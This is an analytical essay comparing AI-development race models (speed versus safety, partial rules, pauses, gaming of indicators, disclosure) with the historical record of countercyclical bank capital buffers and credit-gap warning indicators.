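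Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, reach a similar conclusion about the number of firms when firms divide scarce resources between speed and safety. Splitting the same total resources among more firms leads them to devote a larger share to speed. Above a critical number of firms, they keep racing even though winning has a negative expected value for them.

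### Rules that bind everyone and rules that bind some

Armstrong and colleagues don't model regulation, but a minimum safety level of 0.5 is easy to add to their two-team case. If the minimum applies to both teams, the follower can't go below 0.5 to catch up. The leader can therefore stay ahead with a safety level of 0.9, and it ends up well above the legal minimum.

If the rule binds only the leader, the follower can win by cutting its safety to 0.1. The chance of disaster is then 90%, which is worse than with no rule.

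| Minimum safety level of 0.5 | Disaster risk when one team leads by 0.4 | Average risk over all capabilities |
|---|---|---|
| No rule | 60% | 42% |
| Binds both teams | 10% | 11% |
| Binds one team, chosen in advance | 90% if that team leads, 10% if it follows | 26% |

On average, the partial rule achieves about half the benefit of the full one. It also reduces the regulated team's chance of winning from 50% to 28%, which gives that team a strong reason to lobby for an exemption.

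*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) studies rules on the speed of AI development. In its model, three labs go through a takeoff period that begins with AI that automates machine-learning engineering and ends with AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab chooses what share of its computing power to use for capability research. A larger share gets the lab to the end of the takeoff sooner but raises the chance of a catastrophe that wipes out every lab's value. For illustration, Gan takes an 18-month takeoff and a 75% chance of catastrophe at full speed from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and assumes that racing labs use half their computing power for research.

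A lab accepts one more month of delay only if this reduces the total hazard by at least

*N* × *r* + κ × (*N* − 1) × π

Here *N* is the number of labs and *r* is the monthly discount rate of 0.25%. κ, set at 0.075, measures how much an early arrival improves a lab's odds of winning the main commercial prize. π is the prize's share of the industry's value, set at one half. With three labs, the first term is three times the discount rate because each lab counts only a third of the hazard that its own speed adds. The hurdle is then 0.75% + 7.5% = 8.25% a month. Under a common rule, no lab can get ahead and the hazard counts in full, so the hurdle is *r*, or 0.25% a month.

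| Research share under the rule | Catastrophe risk if it binds all three labs | Catastrophe risk if it binds one |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 52% | 68% |
| 5% | 40% | 65% |
| 0.06%, the labs' best common choice | 6% | 57% |

In each row, restraining one lab achieves less than a third as much as the common rule. The strictest rule would lengthen the takeoff from 18 months to 69.

Requiring more safety work reduces risk much less if labs remain free to speed up. In Gan's model, if every lab must spend 25% of its computing power on safety research instead of 5%, labs raise the share spent on capability research from 50% to 75%, and risk drops only to 54%. Adding a common speed limit to the same safety requirement lowers risk to 4%. The extra test hours and audits in Mehta's buffers could also lead labs to increase capability research unless they came with limits on deployment or research.

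### What race intensity implies about timing

Gan's formula also shows how the risk changes as a race intensifies. The risk is 49% if arriving early matters half as much as in the main case, and 81% if it matters twice as much. The best common pace for a rule to set stays the same throughout, because κ does not appear in the hurdle for a common rule. A more intense race therefore widens the gap between what labs do and what they would jointly choose, as a boom does with banks.

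A fixed limit on speed would meet this need without any indicator, because it would constrain developers little in calm periods and heavily in a race. This seriously challenges the countercyclical idea. Banks need relief in a slump because capital becomes scarce, but the race models include no similar scarcity. The argument for temporary relief would apply to AI if safeguards became much more expensive at certain times, for example because every developer needed the same few testers.

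Another reason to vary the rule is that companies and governments may tolerate only a limited delay. If a common rule can postpone arrival by at most 12 months, the best constant research share in Gan's model still leaves a 47% risk. The authority then has to choose when to use those months of delay. The next table extends Gan's formula for a pause at the start of the takeoff and assumes that development resumes at its old pace after the pause.

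| When a one-month pause begins | Risk over the whole takeoff |
|---|---|
| No pause | 75% |
| At the start | 72% |
| Month 15, halfway up the capability scale | 74% |
| Month 17, three quarters of the way up | 78% |

A month of delay gives safety research time to reduce all the hazard still ahead by about 8%, but it also keeps the current system in use for another month. Late in development, that system is already dangerous and less hazard lies ahead, so pausing capability research increases the overall risk. An indicator that reacts late, as the credit gap did in Britain in 2006, could therefore trigger a pause when the authority should instead restrict the use of the existing system.

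### When developers expect the tightening

None of these race models includes a regulator who tightens safeguards when an indicator rises, but the incentives in them still suggest how developers would respond if they expected a trigger to be activated.

Suppose a new safety level will add two months of testing to every model released after 1 June. A lab that skips some of its current tests and releases in May gains two months on its rivals. In Gan's contest, a two-month lead over two equally placed rivals raises a lab's chance of winning the prize from 33% to 37%. If the prize is worth half the industry's value, the lab profits from rushing even if this cuts everyone's chance of survival by 5%. If all three labs rush, none gains a lead and everyone's chance of survival falls by about 14%.

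The bank buffer largely avoids this problem because it applies to a bank's whole stock of loans. A loan made the day before an increase needs as much capital as one made the day after, so banks gain little by hurrying. An AI rule could do the same by covering every system in use, including those released before the trigger. The lab that released its model in May would then have to restrict access to it until it had completed the extra tests. This would remove most of the reward for rushing, although the lab might still have won customers in the meantime.

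A leader may also rush when it plans to stop by itself. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, study two firms that can race or pause at any moment while a safety threshold rises at a steady rate. Disaster becomes possible once the leading firm's capability passes the threshold. From some starting points, the leader's best plan is to race further ahead, then pause while its rival and the threshold catch up. An expected sector-wide pause could encourage the same behaviour, since a firm may want the largest possible lead when it has to stop.

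### Moving work and spoiling the indicator

Developers can also avoid a rule by moving work outside its scope, just as borrowers can turn to lenders that aren't subject to the bank buffer. A company might train its riskiest models through an affiliate abroad, or keep them for internal use if the rule covers only public releases. Customers and researchers might move to an unregulated rival.

Unregulated rivals may then speed up or slow down, depending on the value of the prize. When one lab slows to the strictest pace in Gan's table, the other two reduce their research share from 50% to 35%, because they no longer need to hurry as much. With three labs and a small restriction, rivals slow down if the prize is worth more than three times what each lab keeps regardless of who wins, and speed up if it is worth less. Gan's main case lies exactly on that boundary, so it offers little guidance on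 how real rivals would behave.

Another problem is that the rule can change the indicator itself. According to Goodhart's law, a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it" for control. Suppose short gaps between model releases have usually meant rushed testing, and the authority therefore tightens safeguards whenever the average gap falls below three months. Developers could release a major new model as an "update" to the old one, which would keep the official gap at six months even during a race.

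The related Lucas critique, from the economist Robert Lucas, applies even if nobody games the figures. Danielsson and Uthemann (2023), in *On the use of artificial intelligence in financial regulations*, explain it with the Phillips curve, an observed pattern in which unemployment was low when inflation was high. When governments tried to use this pattern to reduce unemployment, companies and workers changed how they set prices and wages. The pattern broke down, and inflation rose without reducing unemployment.

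In the release example, developers that expect the trigger might hire more testers and check each model properly in less time. Short gaps would then no longer mean poor testing, and the authority would tighten unnecessarily. But if developers trust the authority to step in before things become dangerous, they may take more risk at every level of the indicator, and a threshold based on past data would then be too high.

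*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) gives a small example of how firms respond to a trigger. In its model, a provider builds a general AI model and firms adapt it for customers. When an audit forces the provider to invest more in safety, firms that were also investing reduce their own spending. A regulator who estimated the audit's benefit from the firms' earlier behaviour would overestimate it.

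Mehta's independent audits and standard scores address deliberate gaming, but they don't prevent honest changes in behaviour. The authority would have to keep checking whether its indicator still correlates with the harm it is meant to predict. It could also use a measure that is expensive to fake. Kashyap and Stein suggest auctioning a few certificates that each let a bank fall short of its capital requirement by $1 million for a year. The price would show how scarce capital was, and the regulator could issue more certificates when it rose. An AI authority might auction a few rights to release a model one month early. A rising price would show that the race was intensifying, and the authority would then sell fewer rights. Kashyap and Stein present their version as preliminary brainstorming, and the AI version has the obvious drawback of selling permission to shorten safety checks.

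### What a public indicator tells rivals

Publishing the indicator and the rule could help officials resist pressure to loosen safeguards. Kashyap and Stein expect regulators to relax capital requirements in a severe recession whatever the law says, so they want the law to state in advance by how much. Otherwise officials will decide case by case, under pressure from the banks. An AI authority would face similar pressure if developers called for looser rules after every rival's launch. The published indicator would let outsiders see whether conditions had changed.

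But rivals can use the same figure to see how close the race is. In Armstrong and colleagues' two-team case, public knowledge of capabilities raises the risk from 33% to 42%. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) found that people who were behind in a race game were more inclined to choose unsafe development. A public ranking could therefore push weaker developers to take fewer precautions. A rule with fixed, published thresholds is also easier to evade. Daníelsson, Macrae and Uthemann (2022), in *Artificial intelligence and systemic risk*, make this point about AI systems that might supervise finance, and note that human regulators can be deliberately vague.

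Fudenberg and Koh reach the opposite conclusion about information. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, firms find it harder to keep to a safe pace when they can hide a new model until its release, because a firm that cheats can build a lead before its rival reacts. Outside evaluators who report on unreleased models would let rivals react sooner. The two papers disagree because Armstrong's teams choose their safety level only once, so information only helps them judge how far to cut it, whereas Fudenberg and Koh's firms can respond to each other, and the prospect of a response deters cheating. Leading AI developers release models several times a year and watch each other closely, which is closer to Fudenberg and Koh's model.

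Faster information does not always help. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) considers firms that can stop only once, and permanently. Each prefers to stop second, after confirming that its rival has stopped. If the firms trust each other only moderately, better monitoring can at first make things worse, because waiting for confirmation becomes more attractive than stopping unconditionally. Further improvements in monitoring make stopping attractive again.

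One compromise is for auditors to see each developer's figures quickly while the public sees only the safeguard level for the whole sector. This would hide the ranking, but a developer could sometimes still work out the gap between itself and a rival. If two developers dominate the index and it stands at 10 points, a developer that contributes 6 can infer that its rival contributes about 4. Publishing only broad bands such as "normal" and "elevated" would make the gap harder to infer, but would also give outsiders less information with which to check the authority.

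### The assumptions that matter most

Most of these results depend on large rewards for being first. Developers have less reason to rush if customers can easily switch to a better model that arrives three months later. The review *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) notes that existing models largely assume that the winner takes all, and that joint testing or shared safety benchmarks could lead developers to cooperate instead of racing.

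Whether firms race also depends on the level of danger. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* implies two cutoffs for a case with two firms, where each firm's profits rise at a rate of 2 with its own capability and fall at a rate of 1 with its rival's, and safety advances at half the maximum speed of development. When the effective hazard is below 0.5, firms do not keep to a safe pace. Between 0.5 and 1, they may either race or hold back, depending on what each expects of the other. Above 1, constant racing is no longer in their interest. A trigger could have the most effect with the least force in the middle range, where it might only have to make each firm expect the other to slow down too.

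The models in Gan and in Fudenberg and Koh leave out the losses a catastrophe would impose on anyone other than the companies. A regulator who included the public's losses would want a slower pace than the companies would jointly choose, so the models understate the case for a rule in this respect.

To be useful, delay also has to make later systems safer. Gan assumes that safety knowledge builds up over time, even with modest spending. Without that assumption, each month of delay only adds a month of exposure, and neither racing labs nor labs under a common rule would slow down. A scheme that held back capability research would therefore have to ensure that someone used the time for safety research.

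## Historical tests of whether warning indicators predict banking crises

A trigger can help only if its indicator usually rises before trouble and stays low the rest of the time. Economists can check this for banks because they have records of several dozen banking crises since the 1950s. The best indicators do much better than chance, but most of their alarms are still false.

### How to score an indicator

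Suppose an alarm is on whenever a country's credit-to-GDP gap is above 6 points. For each quarter in the historical data, a researcher records whether the alarm was on and whether a crisis began in the next three years. The hit rate is the share of crises that an alarm preceded. The false alarm rate is the share of quiet quarters, those with no crisis in the following three years, in which the alarm was on. Lead time also matters, since an alarm one month before a crisis is of little use to banks that need a year to raise capital.

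A lower threshold catches more crises but causes more false alarms. To compare indicators without choosing a threshold, researchers plot the hit rate against the false alarm rate for every possible threshold and measure the area under the curve. A coin toss scores 0.5 and a perfect indicator scores 1. A score of 0.8 means there is an 80% chance that the indicator is higher in a randomly chosen pre-crisis quarter than in a randomly chosen quiet one.

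Most alarms can be false even when an indicator scores well, because crises are rare. Suppose a crisis follows in 4% of cases, and an indicator has a hit rate of 75% and a false alarm rate of 20%. The table shows the results for 1,000 cases.

| | Crisis follows | No crisis follows | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm on | 30 | 192 | 222 |
| Alarm off | 10 | 768 | 778 |
| Total | 40 | 960 | 1,000 |

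Only 30 of the 222 alarms, or about 13.5%, are correct. The alarm is still informative, because the chance of a crisis is only 1.3% when it is off. There are 6.4 false alarms for every correct one, so acting on every alarm is worthwhile only if the benefit of being prepared for a real crisis is more than 6.4 times the harm of acting on a false alarm.

The share of alarms that are right also depends on the length of the forecast. If the chance of a crisis is 4% each year and the years are independent, the chance of at least one in three years is about 11.5%. With the same hit and false alarm rates, about a third of the alarms would then be right.

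### The record of the credit gap

In *Anchoring countercyclical capital buffers*, Drehmann, Borio and Tsatsaronis (2011) compared the credit gap with 14 other indicators. They used data from 36 countries, starting in 1960 where possible, and covering 49 crises, 36 of which had enough data to test the gap. They left out the two years after each crisis began, since a crisis that has already started doesn't need predicting. The last column of the table divides the false alarm rate by the hit rate, so lower is better and an indicator no better than chance scores 100%.

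| Alarm when the gap exceeds | Hit rate | False alarm rate | Noise-to-signal ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 89% | 38% | 43% |
| 4 points | 83% | 29% | 35% |
| 6 points | 75% | 21% | 28% |
| 8 points | 69% | 16% | 23% |
| 10 points | 67% | 11% | 16% |
| 12 points | 53% | 8% | 14% |

The Basel formula switches the buffer on at 2 points and raises it to the maximum at 10. On this record, some buffer would have been in place before nearly nine in ten crises, but also in more than a third of quiet quarters. The full buffer would have been in place before two thirds of crises.

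Joining the published points with straight lines gives an area under the curve of roughly 0.84. This somewhat overstates predictive accuracy, because a crisis counts as predicted if the alarm was on at any time in the three years before it, whereas every quiet quarter counts separately.

Drehmann and colleagues looked for the indicator with the lowest noise-to-signal ratio among those that caught at least two thirds of crises. The credit gap had the lowest ratio, at 16%, and credit growth minus GDP growth had the next lowest, at 23%. The ratio was 30% for growth in property prices, 60% for GDP growth and 79% for bank profits.

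The gap also often signals a crisis early enough for banks to raise capital. At a threshold of 10, the hit rate drops from 67% to 58% if only alarms in the second and third years before a crisis are counted, which would give banks at least a year to act.

These figures rest on few crises. A hit rate of 67% means 24 out of 36. Even if the crises were independent, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 50% to 80%, and the uncertainty is larger because many of them began together in 2007 and 2008. The test is also partly circular, because Drehmann and colleagues justified the filter's smoothing parameter by how often crises occurred in the same sample, and the Basel Committee chose its thresholds by studying past crises.

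Some of the false alarms were still useful. An alarm four years before a crisis counts as false, although capital that a bank built up then would have helped it during the crisis. An alarm also counts as false if it preceded severe banking strains that a government contained before they became a crisis.

The gap was much worse at showing when to release the buffer. None of the economic or banking indicators signalled as many as two thirds of crises as they began. Corporate borrowing costs jumped to more than two percentage points above the government's in three of the four crises with data, but such jumps were so common at other times that they were almost worthless as a signal.

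### When credit and asset prices rise together

Property and share prices fall too early to guide the buffer on their own, but they can help show which credit booms are dangerous. Greenwood, Hanson and colleagues (2022), in *Predictable Financial Crises*, studied 42 countries from 1950 to 2016. They put a country in a "red zone" when credit growth over the past three years was in the top fifth of the sample and asset price growth in the top third. They assessed businesses and households separately, using business credit and share prices for businesses, and household credit and house prices for households.

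The table shows how often a crisis began within three years.

| Credit growth over the past three years | Asset prices in the weakest third | Middle third | Strongest third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business credit, middle fifth | 4% | 8% | 11% |
| Business credit, fastest fifth | 19% | 19% | 45% |
| Household credit, middle fifth | 11% | 3% | 1% |
| Household credit, fastest fifth | 28% | 13% | 37% |

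The risk of a banking crisis was about 7% when neither credit nor asset prices were growing fast. It was 19% when business credit alone was growing fast, and 45% when share prices were booming too. At 45%, acting is justified if the benefit of a correct alarm is at least about 1.2 times the harm from a false one. The risk was also high when household credit was growing fast but house prices were weak, perhaps because some of those countries were already entering a crisis.

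Crises were often slow to arrive. In the first year after a red-zone reading, the risk of a crisis was only 13% for businesses and 14% for households, compared with 4% in an average year. The United States was in the household red zone from 2002 to 2006, before its crisis in 2007. An authority that acted on the first reading would have had time to build a buffer, but would also have had to defend it through several years without a crisis.

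A red-zone reading in either sector preceded 64% of crises, so the indicator also missed more than a third of them. The 45% figure comes from about 75 country-years, but these were often consecutive, as in Sweden from 1987 to 1989, so they represent fewer separate booms.

Greenwood and colleagues set their cutoffs for fast growth using the whole sample, so nobody could have known the cutoffs at the time. The results were similar when they recalculated the cutoffs using only earlier data, and also held when the analysis stopped before the 2008 crisis. These checks make it less likely that the pattern is a product of hindsight.

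Booms in other countries also affect a country's risk of crisis. Germany was nowhere near the red zone in 2007, but about a third of the countries in the sample were in it. With this included, the model put Germany's risk of a crisis within three years at 37%, and one began in 2008. Similarly, Drehmann and colleagues weighted countries' credit gaps by where banks had lent, which gave a better picture of the trouble at German and Swiss banks. Those banks lost money largely on foreign loans, notably to American borrowers.

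### Gaps at the time and gaps in hindsight

A regulator has to calculate the trend without knowing how credit will move next. If credit is 160% of GDP and the filter estimates the trend at 152%, the gap is 8 points and the buffer is about 1.9%. If credit then keeps climbing for five years, running the same filter on the longer series will count much of the earlier rise as part of the trend. The new trend estimate for the original quarter might be 157%, which would reduce the gap to 3 points and the buffer to 0.3%.

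In *The unreliability of credit-to-GDP ratio gaps in real-time*, Edge and Meisenzahl (2011) measured how much later data changed estimates of the US credit-to-GDP gap from 1980 to 2010. They compared the gap estimated from data up to each quarter with the gap for the same quarter estimated from all data up to 2010. The two estimates had a correlation of 0.73 and opposite signs 27% of the time. The earlier estimate was on average 2.6 points higher, which adds about 0.8 percentage points to the buffer in the range where the Basel formula raises it with the gap. The largest downward revision was 10 points, enough to lower the buffer from its maximum to zero.

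Of the quarters in which the gap looked exceptionally high at the time (in the top tenth of its history), only 40% still looked that way in hindsight. But of the quarters in which it looked exceptionally high in hindsight, 91% had also looked that way at the time. A regulator using the gap would therefore have raised the buffer too often but seldom missed a real peak.

Edge and Meisenzahl also estimated the effect of acting on a false alarm. For the last quarter of 2001, many ways of calculating the trend showed excessive credit, but revised estimates for that quarter no longer did. A 2% buffer then would have left American banks $24 billion short of capital. Using earlier estimates of how banks respond to a shortfall, they calculated that lending would have fallen by between $45 billion and $141 billion. Loan volume actually stayed flat over the following year. With the largest estimated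 fall, it would have shrunk about as much as in the credit crunches after the recessions of 1990–91 and 2007–09.

Drehmann and colleagues call this criticism misleading. They argue that the gap should be judged by whether it predicts crises using the data available at the time, because regulators can't use data from the future. They also tested the gap calculated with hindsight, and it did no better. Its best noise-to-signal ratio was 17%, against 16% for the ordinary gap.

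Edge and Meisenzahl judge a warning by whether the hindsight gap also shows excessive credit, while Drehmann and colleagues judge it by whether a crisis follows. The second standard is more relevant to a buffer meant to protect banks in a crisis. By that standard, one of Edge and Meisenzahl's false alarms, in the second quarter of 2003, counts as a correct warning. The United States was then in Greenwood and colleagues' household red zone, and a crisis followed four years later. The alarm in late 2001 is harder to defend, since it came at the bottom of a recession and almost six years before the crisis.

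Even if the gap predicts well on average, large revisions cause practical problems. A regulator has to justify a higher buffer to banks, which is difficult if revised data later show no boom. The implied buffer can also change with the choice of data. For Britain in the second quarter of 2004, the Basel Committee's 2010 figures imply a buffer of zero, but the data that Döme and Sigmund used in 2025 imply 1.03%.

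### Disputes over the filter and over GDP

The economist James Hamilton made a more basic objection in his 2018 article *Why You Should Never Use the Hodrick-Prescott Filter*. In Döme and Sigmund's summary, he argued that the filter creates cycles that are not in the underlying data, behaves inconsistently at the ends of a series and often uses too high a smoothing parameter. He proposed replacing it with linear projection, which predicts today's value from values several years old and treats the prediction error as the gap. If the predicted credit ratio is 148% and the actual ratio is 156%, the gap is 8 percentage points.

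Mathias Drehmann and James Yetman replied in the same year with *Why you should use the Hodrick-Prescott filter – at least to generate credit gaps*. According to Döme and Sigmund, the paper's results disproved the claim that linear projections were a better alternative. The reply is consistent with earlier tests by Drehmann and colleagues, in which the noise-to-signal ratio was 16% with the high smoothing parameter of 400,000, 30% with the standard value of 1,600, and 22% with a straight-line trend.

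A warning indicator only has to be high before crises and low otherwise, so the filter could still be useful even if Hamilton is right that it describes credit poorly. But this defence depends entirely on the past record. If nobody can explain why one trend should work better than another, there is less reason to expect the one that has worked best to keep doing so when lending changes.

One way to avoid the problem is to drop the trend. Gonzalez, Marinho and Lima (2017), in *Re-anchoring countercyclical capital buffers*, re-evaluated the gap in 34 countries and proposed an approach focused on credit growth. Credit growth is easier to calculate and explain, but it produced more false alarms than the gap in the tests by Drehmann and colleagues.

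Rafael Repullo and Jesús Saurina objected in 2011 to measuring credit against GDP. When GDP falls, the credit ratio rises even if nobody borrows more. Suppose a country has €1,560 billion of credit and a GDP of €1,000 billion, so its ratio is 156%. With a trend of 150%, the gap is 6 points and the buffer is 1.25%. If GDP drops by 4% and credit stays the same, the ratio rises to 162.5%. Unless the trend moves much, the gap grows to about 12 points and the buffer rises to its maximum of 2.5%. The rule would tighten in a recession, which its designers wanted to avoid.

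Repullo and Saurina would use GDP growth as the guide instead. Drehmann and colleagues reply that the business cycle and the credit cycle are different. Inflation-adjusted credit kept growing in more than half of the recessions in their data, and GDP growth was one of the worst predictors of crises.

GDP growth would be a poor guide to when to build the buffer, but the credit gap can also wrongly signal a need for a larger buffer when the economy turns down. The American alarm of late 2001 shows that this can happen without a banking crisis that would prompt the authority to release the buffer. The authority could simply ignore any rise in the gap that comes from falling GDP. In the example, it would keep using the old GDP figure of €1,000 billion until the economy recovered, and the buffer would stay at 1.25%.

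### Would the buffer have paid for the bank rescues?

Predicting a crisis is useful only if the buffer is big enough to help. Döme and Sigmund calculated how much capital the Basel formula would have required in the European Union if it had existed before the 2007–2008 crisis. They applied the formula to each country's credit gap and multiplied the resulting rate by an estimate of its banks' risk-weighted assets. They found that banks would have had an extra €287 billion of capital by the end of 2006 (€289 billion elsewhere in the paper). For comparison, EU governments spent about €240 billion supporting financial institutions between 2007 and 2017.

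The total appears to contain a large currency error. Hungary accounts for €182 billion of it, because the paper lists Hungary's bank credit as €11.3 trillion, more than seven times Spain's. That figure would make sense in forints, which traded at roughly 250 to the euro. The Danish, Swedish and Czech figures also seem to be in local currency. The seven euro-area countries with a positive rate account for only about €55 billion, and a rough conversion of the other four countries' figures brings the total to about €60 billion, a quarter of the state support. The full figure would be higher, because the breakdown leaves out Britain, which was then an EU member and had a guide rate of 1.84%.

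The error doesn't affect the buffer rates, which are more encouraging. The formula would have set the maximum of 2.5% from 2004 through 2006 in Ireland, Spain, Greece and Portugal, which all later had severe crises. But at the end of 2006 it would have set only 0.25% in France and nothing in Belgium or the Netherlands, which the crisis also hit hard. Germany would have had no buffer either.

Even if the extra capital had come to €287 billion, this would not show that it could have averted the crisis or the rescues. Capital held by Spanish banks does not cover losses at Belgian banks, and even within a country, one bank's capital does not cover another's losses. Suppose ten banks each have an extra €1 billion, and one of them loses €6 billion more than its ordinary capital can absorb. Its buffer covers €1 billion and the state still has to provide €5 billion, although the other nine banks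 have €9 billion in extra capital.

The calculation also assumes that banks would not have changed their behaviour. Banks normally hold more capital than regulators require, and they might have met the new requirement partly by letting this margin shrink. Döme and Sigmund therefore describe their estimate as an upper bound. But a higher requirement might also have slowed lending during the boom and reduced later losses. Better-capitalised banks might have kept their lenders' confidence for longer, reducing the need for governments to intervene. The historical credit gaps don't show how large these effects would have been.

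State support also differs from losses. Drehmann and colleagues estimate that major banks worldwide wrote down $1.3 trillion between mid-2007 and the end of 2010. Shareholders and other investors bore most of this loss before any government stepped in. A buffer that matched the cost of the rescues might still have been too small to keep banks lending, which is the buffer's main purpose.

### Shocks that credit cannot predict

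All these tests count only banking crises. A pandemic that closes shops and factories without causing a banking crisis does not count as a miss, so an indicator can score well without warning of such events. The negative credit gaps before Covid-19 probably reflected credit conditions accurately, since Döme and Sigmund note that other indicators showed no excess either, but they had no bearing on whether a virus would spread.

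The historical record therefore supports using the gap to prepare for crises that grow out of years of heavy borrowing, while a positive neutral rate protects better against sudden shocks. An AI index would start without a comparable list of past crises, so its designers could not yet calculate its hit rate or false alarm rate.

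## Records of what authorities did when indicators rose

Dozens of countries adopted the countercyclical capital buffer for banks after 2010, but most still had it set at zero when the pandemic began. Those that raised it paid some attention to household credit and house prices, and very little to the credit-to-GDP gap, which the Basel Committee had recommended. Many countries have since begun building the buffer without waiting for any indicator to rise.

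### Who had a buffer in March 2020

In the International Monetary Fund (IMF) staff paper *Rethinking Macroprudential Capital Buffers*, Miettinen and Nier (2025) count 17 jurisdictions with a positive countercyclical capital buffer rate when Covid-19 struck. Another 66 had a legal framework for the buffer but nothing to release. The paper's table includes increases that authorities had announced but not yet brought into force.

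| Rate | Jurisdictions |
|---|---|
| 2.5% | Norway, Sweden |
| 2% | Britain, Czech Republic, Denmark, Hong Kong, Iceland, Nepal, Slovakia, Switzerland |
| 1.5% | Bulgaria |
| 1% | Ireland, Lithuania |
| 0.5% | Belgium, France, Luxembourg |
| 0.25% | Germany |

At most 15 of the 17 places had a general buffer in force, and many of those had acted late. Germany set its rate in the second quarter of 2019 but cancelled it in March 2020, before any bank had to meet it. Switzerland's buffer applied only to housing loans. The European Central Bank (ECB) reported in 2019 that Slovakia and Lithuania were the only euro area countries with a rate above zero until February of that year.

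According to *Using the countercyclical capital buffer to build resilience early in the cycle* (2025), a joint report by the ECB and the European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB), regulators freed €140 billion of bank capital in the euro area at the start of the pandemic. Only €12 billion of this came from the countercyclical buffer.

A rate of zero doesn't prove that an authority ignored a warning. In Döme and Sigmund's European data, the credit gap was negative in more than three quarters of the readings between 2015 and 2023, so the Basel formula usually gave zero as well.

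### How closely rates followed the credit gap

Döme and Sigmund compared the formula with the rates that authorities in 29 European countries announced from late 2014 to the end of 2023. Because credit figures arrive late, they matched each decision with the formula's rate two quarters earlier. When the formula's rate rose by 1 percentage point, the announced rate changed by an estimated −0.03 points, with a margin of error from about −0.19 to 0.13. If authorities had followed the formula, the announced rate would have risen by about 1 point. Using a delay of four quarters gave a similar result.

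This rules out close adherence to the formula. It is weaker evidence of how authorities respond to a large boom, because the period contained few large booms. Some authorities also use their own versions of the gap. The ESRB's *Review of macroprudential policy* (2018) describes countries with several nationally adjusted gaps, and therefore several reference rates. An authority that followed one of these could appear to follow no gap at all when tested against the standard one.

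On average, authorities were stricter than the formula, setting a rate of 0.30% compared with the formula's 0.16%. Countries that had committed to a positive neutral rate raised the average by setting rates of about 1.1%, while the others averaged less than 0.1%.

Döme and Sigmund conclude that a country's commitment to hold a buffer in ordinary times explains its rate better than anything else they tested. The finding is close to circular, since a country with that commitment will have a higher rate than one without it. They also treat the Czech Republic, Iceland, Norway and Sweden as having had such a policy since 2015, although the ECB/ESRB report dates the change in European strategies from 2017. If they classified a country this way partly because its rate was high, the classification can't explain the high rate.

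### Household credit, house prices and calm markets

The ESRB recommends that authorities also look at measures such as loan growth, property prices, the current account and the strength of bank balance sheets. Döme and Sigmund conclude that these don't explain the buffer rates either, but their results for household lending are less clear-cut. In three of their six models, countries where household loans had grown ten percentage points more over two years had rates about 0.25 to 0.4 percentage points higher. Those three models mostly compare countries with one another. In the other three, which track changes within each country, the link is weaker and could be due to chance.

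In *Is a macroprudential reaction function emerging and is it sensible?* (2021), Aikman, Bridges and colleagues found a clearer pattern in 15 advanced economies between 2012 and 2019. On average, an authority had a 17% chance of raising its buffer in a given year. The chance was about 31% if household credit had been growing unusually fast (one standard deviation above the country's norm), and about 30% if house prices had been growing fast or financial markets were calm. Most of the 12 European countries that had raised their buffer or announced an increase by March 2019 gave both credit and house prices as reasons, according to *Countercyclical capital regulation in a small open economy DSGE model*.

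Edge and Liang (2022), in *Financial Stability Committees and the Basel III Countercyclical Capital Buffer*, also found that credit growth made a buffer increase much more likely, while the credit gap had no significant effect. These findings are compatible because lending can grow quickly for years after a deep slump while the ratio of credit to GDP remains far below its old trend.

*How Do Regulators Set the Countercyclical Capital Buffer?* (Herz and Keller, 2023) found that authorities responded to house prices and to the share of loans that borrowers had stopped repaying. It calls their neglect of the gap a puzzle. Döme and Sigmund point out that the study's sample includes only countries that had already activated the buffer. The study can therefore help explain what influences authorities that use the buffer, but not why so many others never activated it.

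Aikman and colleagues judged these responses against GDP at risk, the growth rate that a country has only a 5% chance of falling below. When risks were at their historical average, authorities typically set a buffer rate of about 1%, and they added about 0.7 percentage points for each point by which GDP at risk worsened. The fit was loose, with Norway, Sweden and Denmark setting higher rates than this pattern implied and the United States, Germany and France setting lower ones.

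Authorities also seem to have concentrated on the most familiar dangers. Fast growth in business credit worsened the bad case almost as much as fast growth in household credit, yet it did not lead to higher buffers. Of all the indicators, the share of income households spent on debt payments had the strongest link to bad outcomes, but authorities did not respond to it. Together, the indicators explained about 30% of the variation in buffer rates.

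### Who decides and who pays

Some of the remaining variation may come from how countries organise the decision. Many have a financial stability committee that brings together the central bank, supervisors and the finance ministry. Edge and Liang found that countries with stronger committees were more likely to raise the buffer. *Stronger financial stability governance leads to greater use of the countercyclical capital buffer*, a Brookings Institution summary of an earlier draft covering 58 countries, describes a strong committee as one with a basis in law, a voting process, a named chair and the power to act or to direct other agencies. Committees with fewer member agencies also used the buffer more.

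Countries were even more likely to raise the buffer when the committee or the finance ministry set the rate itself. Edge and Liang suggest that giving a new body this task forces a country to create a regular process for assessing risk and makes clear who is responsible if nobody acts. When a bank regulator adds the buffer to its existing duties, other agencies have less chance to challenge its decisions.

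Edge and Liang (2019) counted three committees that could act directly, ten that could make recommendations which other agencies had to follow or publicly reject, and 34 that could only meet and discuss. The evidence that strong committees cause more action is suggestive at best, because only 14 countries had used the buffer by early 2019. Countries already worried about credit booms might also have been more willing to create strong committees.

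How supervision is funded may also matter. Döme and Sigmund found that buffer rates were about 0.4 to 0.6 percentage points higher where banks did not help pay for their own supervision. Supervisors may be reluctant to burden the companies that fund them, or may have too little money to do the work. But only seven countries funded supervision without money from banks, and four of them (Greece, Italy, Portugal and Romania) had no buffer in March 2020. The result probably depends heavily on the other three, Sweden, the Czech Republic and Bulgaria, which may have had higher rates for unrelated reasons.

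Authorities with bank funding also appeared to follow the Basel formula more closely. The formula usually gave zero in that period, so banks that disliked the buffer would have had good reason to defend the formula.

### The United States

The United States has never set its countercyclical capital buffer (CCyB) above zero, according to bankregblog's *Activating the CCyB*. The Federal Reserve adopted a policy statement in 2016 on how it would set the rate, and the framework was still in the federal regulations that CustomsMobile republished in August 2026. The Federal Reserve's test is whether vulnerabilities across the financial system are "meaningfully above normal". Officials may consider any number of measures in deciding this, so no particular reading obliges them to act.

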